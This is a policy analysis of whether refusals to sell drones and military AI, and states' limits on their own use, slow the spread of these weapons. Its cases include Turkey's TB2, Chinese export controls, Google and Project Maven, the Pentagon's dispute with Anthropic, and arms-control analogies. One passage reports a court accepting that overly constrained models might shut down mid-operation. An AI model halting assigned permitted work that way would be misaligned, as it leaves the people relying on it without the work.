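Despite its restraint, the United States sold many drones. SIPRI's database of arms transfers records 294 sales or transfers of armed and unarmed military drones between 2001 and 2023, and five countries made 275 of them. The last column uses an old SIPRI classification of arms sellers, in which restrictive sellers supply close allies and attach conditions, industrial sellers want revenue, and hegemonic sellers want influence over the buyer.

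| Seller | Transfers, 2001 to 2023 | Share | Type of seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 101 | 34% | Industrial |
| United States | 82 | 28% | Restrictive |
| Turkey | 42 | 14% | Hegemonic, within its region |
| China | 39 | 13% | Hegemonic, within its region |
| Iran | 11 | 4% | Hegemonic, to a lesser extent |
| All others | 19 | 6% | |

The United States made twice as many transfers as China in those years, but nearly all of its customers got unarmed aircraft. Unarmed drones can still find targets for other weapons, so the refusal covered only part of drone warfare.

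A dominant seller may also supply much of the know-how needed to use a system. In November 2019 the government in Tripoli, which was losing a civil war, offered Turkey concessions on oil and gas off the Libyan coast in return for drones. Turkey sent TB2s with pilots, training and electronic warfare equipment, and the Libyan government's forces drove back the attack on the capital. A buyer with almost no capacity to adopt armed drones on its own could therefore use them within months, but it depended on Turkey to do so.

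These shares are already out of date. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer SIPRI data in which the United States and Iran account for 86 per cent of military drone exports, because each was supplying one side of the same war. The two sets of figures may count different things, since a single deal can cover thousands of cheap drones.

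### Turkey builds its own, then sells it

Around the end of the 2000s, Turkey asked the United States for armed drones to use against the Kurdistan Workers' Party, but Congress would not approve the sale. The Turkish firm Baykar test-fired a missile from its TB2 drone in December 2015, so the refusal delayed Turkey by roughly six years. The refusal also left Turkey with a smaller aircraft, since the TB2 carries about 150 kg of weapons, roughly a tenth of what the American Reaper carries.

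Turkey already had a state programme to build a large drone before the refusal, and Gilli and Gilli cited its early failures in 2016. Turkey might well have armed a drone of its own eventually even if Congress had agreed, though with less urgency.

Turkey then faced a second refusal. The TB2 found and marked targets with a Canadian sensor that combined a camera and a laser designator. Canada suspended exports of the sensor in October 2020, during the Nagorno-Karabakh war, and cancelled the permits the following April after concluding that Azerbaijan had used it in the war. Baykar switched to a sensor made by the Turkish firm Aselsan. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it is as good as the Canadian one, but the change did not hold back sales. CNAS (2024) found that six countries acquired military drones for the first time in 2022, and all six bought armed TB2s.

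Turkey has since supplied many states with their first armed drones. An American sale might have led to less spread than the refusal did, because Turkey could not have resold Reapers without Washington's permission. CNAS argues more broadly that American adherence to the MTCR opened the market to China and Turkey.

### Did refusal at least buy time or quality?

Defenders of export limits can reply that finding a substitute takes time and that the substitute may be worse. The dates partly support this. In the nine years after the first American strike, two more states acquired armed drones, and in the next nine years 18 did. During the first period, the United States and Israel were the only countries that exported drones of this class, and both limited their sales. Acquisitions sped up when a seller outside the export-control regime appeared.

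The delay was at most nine years, and may have been shorter, because armed drones were new and some governments may not have wanted them until they had watched the American campaigns for a few years. Once China was selling them, each buyer's delay was short. By CNAS's count, Chinese drone sales peaked in 2014, only three years after the jump in new owners began.

The evidence on the quality of Chinese drones also favours the defenders of export limits, though less clearly. Fortune's *These countries have armed drones* (2016) put the price of a Chinese CH-4 at about a quarter of a Reaper's and reported that two had crashed during trials in Algeria. Jordan disliked its Chinese drones enough to try to sell them. But although the CH-4 carries roughly a fifth of a Reaper's load, two or four missiles are plenty for attacking a pickup truck in the desert. Iraq and Nigeria both used Chinese drones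 in combat.

According to the Center for the Study of the Drone, RUSI researchers found that armed drones had measurably changed how air operations were conducted in only three of the seven Middle Eastern countries they studied. Gilli and Gilli would see this as proof that owning a drone is easier than using it well. But it is weak evidence that export limits work, because the survey did not compare buyers who were refused with buyers who were supplied.

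The MTCR's payload threshold also weakened it. Its drafters were thinking of vehicles that could deliver a nuclear warhead, so they set the threshold at 500 kg, which is more than either the CH-4 or the TB2 carries. Turkey, a member since 1997, could still export the TB2 after an ordinary review. China, which makes the CH-4, has never joined the regime.

CNAS argued in 2017 that basic drone technology had spread too widely to stop, but that the United States could still slow the spread of features such as stealth, protected communications and advanced autonomy. Later evidence casts doubt on this for autonomy. Small commercial computers are much easier to smuggle than a Reaper drone, and most of the processors that Bondar traced in Russian drones were American, even though Western governments had banned such sales to Russia.

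### Washington changes its mind

For about four years the United States tried to persuade other MTCR members, including Britain, Canada, France and Germany, to exempt drones, but they refused. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat slow drones like the Reaper as part of the regime's less restricted category. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft.

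The United States has continued to loosen its limits on arms exports. *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026), from the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, reports a White House plan from August to simplify arms exports so that allies can contribute more to collective defence. That month, CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) described an American push to export more drones. CENTCOM also invited Middle Eastern partners to field one-way attack drones that month, so the United States now offers armed drones to a region where it refused them a decade ago.

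After American restraint on drone exports ended in 2020, new buyers went to Turkey rather than the United States, which suggests that American refusals had not been the main thing holding them back from American drones. American drones cost more and take longer to arrive, which may explain much of this. Still, sellers that gained customers during the years of restraint kept them afterward.

### China limits drone parts

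China is in a stronger position with drone parts than the United States ever was with armed drones, because its factories make most of the world's small motors, batteries and flight controllers. From September 2023 China required export licences for some drones and components, and a year later it added infrared cameras and other parts and forbade exports of civilian drones for military use. The commerce ministry said the controls were meant to protect national security and did not target any particular country, but President Zelensky complained that Russia escaped them.

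Ukraine builds drones by the million despite China's export limits, and its factories still use Chinese parts, many of which arrive through intermediaries. Ukrainian firms also began to make their own parts. In March 2025, 18 months after the first Chinese controls, the manufacturer Vyriy Drone delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it said contained only Ukrainian components. These were a tiny share of national output.

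Western makers, with smaller orders and stricter rules about where parts come from, found it harder to replace Chinese parts. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on the American drone company Skydio over its sales to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier, rationed customers to one battery per drone and did not expect a replacement supplier until the following spring. Doing without Chinese parts is costly, though the hundredfold increase in cost that one maker cited to Steckler is surely extreme.

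The US government now wants to end its dependence on Chinese parts, but it cannot do so quickly either. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio equipment, has put foreign-made drones and parts on a list of banned products. *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in July the agency extended exceptions to that ban until 2028. It probably did so because American makers still need some of the parts. China's export limits have raised costs and pushed its customers to build their own supply, but after several years neither Ukraine nor the United States has replaced Chinese parts.

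### Google leaves Project Maven

Companies can refuse too. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work on Project Maven and saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". Managers answered that the software only flagged images for people to review. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. It also published principles that ruled out work on weapons, but promised to keep helping armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity. Robert Work, who had started the project as deputy defence secretary, replied that Google was ignoring the lives the software might save.

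According to CSIS, Palantir took over shortly afterwards and has been the main contractor since. No public record shows a gap in the programme, which already had several smaller contractors and kept Google's software until the contract ran out. Maven's early models were poor, but they had also been poor while Google was working on them. Google's engineers might have improved them faster than their successors did. If so, the refusal left the Pentagon with somewhat less accurate models for a few years, but nobody has published the test results needed to check this.

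The programme was still running when Google dropped the pledge about weapons from its principles in February 2025. By the spring of 2026, the company had agreed to supply its AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Google decided to leave, while Anthropic wanted to stay on terms that the Pentagon rejected. Anthropic's Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on classified military networks, through a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024. For more than a year, it supplied all of Maven's language-model functions. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon had initially accepted those terms.

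In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court record. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the term. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage American systems.

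The Pentagon's stated reason was that a vendor restricting the lawful use of a critical capability inserts itself into the chain of command and endangers troops, as quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Hegseth said soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

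Amodei answered that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Anthropic also said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judges have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and called the government's record of justification "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and accepted that overly constrained models might shut down in the middle of an operation. On 13 October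 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

Scientific American reported that the Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI for classified networks within hours of blacklisting Anthropic. Deals with xAI, now part of SpaceX, and Google followed. Installing the new models took much longer. One defence official admitted in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) that removing Claude would be a "huge pain", and Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing alternatives in June. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil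 Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, saying on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago".

The order of 6 March set a limit of 180 days, which ran out on 2 September. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The change took about seven months, during which the Pentagon kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran, which began the day after the blacklisting. Amodei said he did not want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat. The dispute therefore never interrupted the use of AI to recommend targets, which Anthropic had not refused.

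Michael says the Pentagon lost nothing. He told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He led the failed negotiations, so he would be unlikely to admit a loss. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to restrictions on the government's platform, which does not let staff build their own AI agents. Neither official compared the models on the same task.

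Anthropic's refusal may have affected the terms its rivals offered. After internal and public pressure, OpenAI added surveillance limits to its deal that resembled Anthropic's. The Pentagon accepted these limits within weeks of expelling Anthropic for insisting on similar ones, so the dispute may have been as much about who sets the limits as about surveillance. There is no public evidence on whether any American weapon now has more autonomy than it would have had under Anthropic's terms.

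### How long each refusal lasted

Every buyer in these cases except the earliest found a substitute. The time it took depended mostly on how many other suppliers were ready.

| Refusal | Who else could supply | What the buyer did | Time lost | Did it end with less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Israeli limits on armed drones before 2011 | Nobody | Waited | Up to nine years | Yes |
| US refusals to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | China | Bought Chinese drones | Probably a few years at most | A lighter drone, much cheaper |
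| US refusal to Turkey | Nobody, for armed drones | Built its own | About six years | A smaller drone, but a large export industry |
| Canadian sensors for the TB2 | One Turkish firm | Switched to it | No visible gap in sales | Unknown |
| Chinese limits on drone parts | Few, at much higher prices | Used intermediaries and began local production | Still continuing | Higher costs |
| Google's exit from Maven | Several firms | Turned to Palantir | No visible gap | Unknown |
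| Anthropic's terms | Three firms, none yet installed on classified networks | Replaced Claude | About seven months | Its officials deny it |

Refusals caused long delays only when every capable seller refused, and the delays ended when one seller agreed to supply the product or the buyer learned to make it. Refusals by AI companies had the least effect, because a language model that runs inside another company's platform is far easier to replace than an aircraft with its crews and spare parts. Palantir, for example, says its software can work with many companies' models.

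The consequences of refusing differ just as much. Google lost one contract and later returned. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other AI companies will have noticed. Buyers have learned from these refusals to keep several suppliers. CSIS quotes Michael as saying that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never be again. France and the Dutch parliament want alternatives to Palantir for much the same reason.

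## When a state limits its own use: policies, declarations and treaties

Refusing to sell a weapon makes it harder for the buyer to get, but a state that limits its own weapons leaves other states free to build them. Its limit can slow the weapons' spread only if other states adopt a similar one and, as a result, go without something they would otherwise have fielded.

A signature shows only that a state has adopted a limit. The limit may not have changed what the state does, since many texts ask for what signatories already do, and a state that never wanted a weapon gives up nothing by renouncing it. Better evidence of restraint would be a cancelled programme, a destroyed stockpile or a test that never took place, in a state with the means and a motive to continue.

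### What the American directive limits

The United States adopted one of the first national policies on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that such weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator don't need this approval, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyberweapons.

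The directive sets a procedure and does not ban anything. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, said at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) makes the same point and says that a number of news reports have got it wrong.

It is hard to find a weapon that the Pentagon's senior review has stopped. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that was autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or officials had waived it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the waiver, which senior officials can grant "in cases of urgent military need". The Pentagon has disclosed little since then about how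 it applies the policy to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A foreign government that wanted to match American restraint would therefore struggle to tell what the United States had given up.

The directive is now under revision. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. If the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, it did so with little publicity. It has been more open about building the forces that would use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials were pressing ahead with the new command Hegseth had proposed.

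A defence official told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the Pentagon's directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The text of the directive does not require that, and it includes a senior review because the Pentagon might one day want a weapon that chooses its targets without an operator.

NOTUS reported that the Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would also require autonomous systems to let operators supervise and intervene, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

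American officials and analysts mostly mention rivals to argue for less caution. In his memorandum, Trump complains that competitors deploy autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy had to leave room to respond to whatever adversaries bring to battle. Bondar and Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from them. They want the United States to experiment as well, though only on its own training grounds.

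### Declarations, summits and votes

American officials hoped other states would follow their example. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the 2023 revision as part of a commitment to lead the world in responsible policy. Three weeks later the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other governments to endorse it.

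The declaration is not legally binding. Its final version, from November 2023, lists measures such as testing systems throughout their lives, training the people who use them and having senior officials oversee the riskiest applications. Parts of it closely follow the Pentagon's own principles, including the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This similarity is clear evidence of where the design came from, but the design is a policy text that the United States wrote and then offered to its partners.

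The first version of the declaration contained one specific limit, that people should keep control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that limit from the November version. By late 2024, fifty-eight states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not Russia or China.

The declaration had no obvious effect on what the endorsing states built. Britain announced its digital targeting web eighteen months after the final version appeared, and France later tested Arcadia. Neither programme breaches the declaration, which asks states to take care over military AI but not to give any of it up. The declaration may have improved testing or training inside ministries, but outsiders cannot see that.

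The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The UN General Assembly has also passed yearly resolutions on autonomous weapons, which are not binding, though the votes show which states support them.

| Text | Who backed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which was not invited |
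| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 states, including the United States | Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 states | Six voted against, including the United States and Russia |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine | The United States and China |

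The number of votes at the General Assembly hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the United States switched sides. Which states vote in favour matters more than how many do, because most of those in favour had no plans to field such weapons. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would like everyone to be bound, but fears being the only one bound.

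A declared limit may exclude very little, as China's position shows. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese working paper then described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody could stop once launched and whose learning exceeded human expectations. Few armies, if any, would want a weapon that met the whole description.

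The one limit on AI that has spread from the United States to a rival is that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France stated this principle in 2022, and President Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed it in November 2024. China gave up very little by agreeing, because no leader wants a machine to take that decision away from him, and neither country is known to have dropped a plan as a result. The American commitment may also have weakened, since Trump's memorandum of June 2026 replaced Biden's guidance on AI in national security, which had included this rule.

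### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a proposal. The talks reached a deadline at the Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026.

Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, followed the drafting line by line in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, relying partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night supporters had dropped the word "protocol" in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions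 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three delegates had deleted the prohibitions and replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate".

A UN arms conference gave government experts a mandate to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, but states put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had argued for voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law already covers these weapons. Switzerland's ambassador, who chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a significant step forward. It commits states to drafting a text, though the United States or Russia can still veto the result.

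Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count at the middle of the week. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. The list does not include the two states that did most to weaken the mandate, both of which have large programmes for autonomous weapons.

None of this is a case of a state giving something up because another had. In the histories of the Lancet, the V2U, LUCAS, Maven and Arcadia, no government cited a rival's restraint as a reason to drop or limit a system. These are only five well-known programmes, and a ministry that quietly shelved a design would leave little trace. Still, governments have an interest in publicising reciprocity, since it makes them look responsible and influential.

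### Satellites, germs and mines

Older limits on other weapons have had longer to produce results. Three have led to responses that outsiders can measure, and these differ greatly.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, scattering more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and endangering everyone's spacecraft. Canada made the same promise within weeks, and more than thirty states had done so by the end of 2023. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for such commitments.

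On paper this is the fastest case of matched restraint, but the states that followed the United States gave up tests they had never carried out, and most could not have. Only the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile. Russia and China voted against the resolution, India abstained, and none of the three made the promise.

No state destroyed a satellite in this way between the American promise and the end of 2025, but this is weak evidence that the promise worked, because such tests are rare. China, India and Russia carried out one each in the fifteen years to 2021. At that rate, a gap of almost four years would occur by chance nearly half the time. The United States also gave up little, because it had shot down a satellite in 2008 and kept the missiles.

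Biological weapons are the case where a state gave up the most. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them, and over the next few years the United States destroyed its stockpile. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and added little for a nuclear power. They also saw that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help weaker states. The treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in April 1972.

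Nixon's decision probably hastened the treaty, but Britain had already proposed a separate ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together until 1971. It signed the treaty, which provided for no inspections, and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

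The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, as the United States did, but secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet programme Biopreparat before he defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's announcement that the United States would give up biological weapons was a trick. When a state cannot check a rival's promise, it may not believe that the rival is holding back.

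States may abandon a limit on their own weapons when their most dangerous neighbour has not accepted it, as happened with the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland joined, and Finland destroyed about a million mines. Russia never joined and laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland followed in April. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

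Norway also borders Russia, but it decided to stay in the mine ban treaty, which shows that a frightened state does not have to abandon a limit. However, Norway's border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, where mines matter less than on the plains of Poland and Lithuania. Norway had also long been one of the treaty's leading supporters. Either its geography or its history of support could explain why it chose differently.

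### When restraint is worth matching

The three cases suggest that a state matches another's restraint when it can check that the other state is keeping its word, it loses little by giving up the weapon, and the weapon has little military value to it at the time. Three cases are too few to establish this as a rule, and the conditions overlap, since a state usually loses little by giving up a weapon of little value. The conditions are still a reasonable starting point for judging military AI.

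| Limit | Can others check it? | Is it cheap to match? | Military value of what is given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive tests against satellites | Yes, radars see the debris | Yes for states without the missiles | Low once a state knows its missile works |
| Biological weapons | No | Yes for states with other deterrents | Low to Nixon's advisers, high to Soviet planners |
| Landmines | Partly, since minefields show but hidden stocks do not | Yes in peacetime | Rose sharply for Russia's neighbours after 2022 |
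| Drones that choose their own targets | Rarely, and only after an attack | Cheaper for armies with plenty of pilots or other weapons | High where jamming is heavy |
| Target-recommendation software | Hardly at all | No, it means giving up speed | High for armies with more data than analysts |

A ban on drones that choose their own targets would be hard to check. Even with wreckage to study, analysts disagreed about whether a pilot could control the V2U, and a drone with a working radio link might switch to choosing its own targets when the link fails. Software can also change overnight without any visible change to the airframe, while a satellite interceptor that hits its target leaves debris for years.

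Drones that hunt on their own have high military value where jamming is heavy, though fibre-optic drones also resist jamming and pilots still get better results. An army with those alternatives could renounce self-guided drones and lose fairly little today, but it might lose a great deal if the software improves. The landmine treaty came under similar strain when the war in Ukraine raised the value of mines.

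Targeting software is harder to limit. Foreign governments cannot see how long an officer looked at a recommendation before approving it, and outsiders cannot check even CENTCOM's own answers about whether AI played a part in a strike. A promise that a person will approve every strike is easy to make, and most governments already make it, so it changes little. A stricter promise, such as a minimum time for each review, would change more, but armies would lose the speed for which they buy the software.

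The American directive has a gap here too. It excludes systems that are not weapons, and Bondar and Mande argue that officials still read it as a rule about drones and munitions, although software that picks targets and assigns weapons to them may have more influence over who is killed. They would define autonomous weapons to include such software, which would then have to go through the directive's senior review. That would limit American use of the software even if no other state copied the rule.

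The Senate proposal for records of how a system chose its targets would partly solve the verification problem, because investigators could consult them after a strike went wrong. But the records would go to the American military and perhaps to Congress. Russia and China would still have to take the United States at its word, and the United States has even less reason to trust their word.

### The best case for committing early

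Supporters of early commitments can reasonably reply that nobody should expect a promise to move a hostile rival within three years, and that its value lies in what it makes possible later. Nixon renounced biological weapons less than three years before the opening of a treaty that almost every state has now joined. The Soviet Union cheated on that treaty, but Russia later had to admit to having broken it, not just to having run a weapons programme. Talks on landmines, like those on autonomous weapons, began in the Geneva convention and stalled there for the same reason. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the convention, and they had a treaty within about a year. The 98 states on the campaign's list could do the same for autonomous weapons.

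Supporters also argue that limits are easiest to adopt before armies have built factories, crews and careers around a weapon. If Bode and Huelss are right that routine use creates norms, a government that waits for agreement allows use to set the norm first. Supporters can also point out that successful restraint is hard to see. A weapon that a ministry never requested leaves no wreckage or contract, so a search for cancelled programmes will understate a norm's effect. The landmine treaty kept mines out of five threatened states for more than a decade, even though Russia had not joined.

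Those are good reasons to think that commitments can bind states that already favour them, but weaker reasons to think they can bind rivals. The states that accepted the limits most readily were those with the least to lose. A treaty outside the Geneva convention would probably repeat that pattern, with Russia and the United States absent and Russia's neighbours unsure how long to remain in it. Supporters would reply that a treaty without the largest armies would still shape what most states buy and what manufacturers can sell to them. It might, and this would matter because so many states now buy armed drones.

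A state can also benefit from limiting its own military use of AI even if its rivals don't do the same. If it tests its weapons properly and keeps its officers responsible for them, it will kill fewer civilians, and fewer of its own soldiers, by mistake. Horowitz told NOTUS that he worries little about the revision of the directive because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. If he is right, much of what governments call restraint is ordinary good practice.

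A commitment needs to be conditional and visible to influence a rival. In the American surveys, many people favoured a treaty but would build the weapons if others did so first. Governments that talk of a prisoner's dilemma seem to reason the same way, and will hold back only while they can see the other side holding back. Few limits on software meet that standard, but some come closer. For example, the readable target list in the Molniya's computer suggests that a captured drone could expose a broken pledge never to put people on such lists, at least until the other side learns to encrypt the computer.
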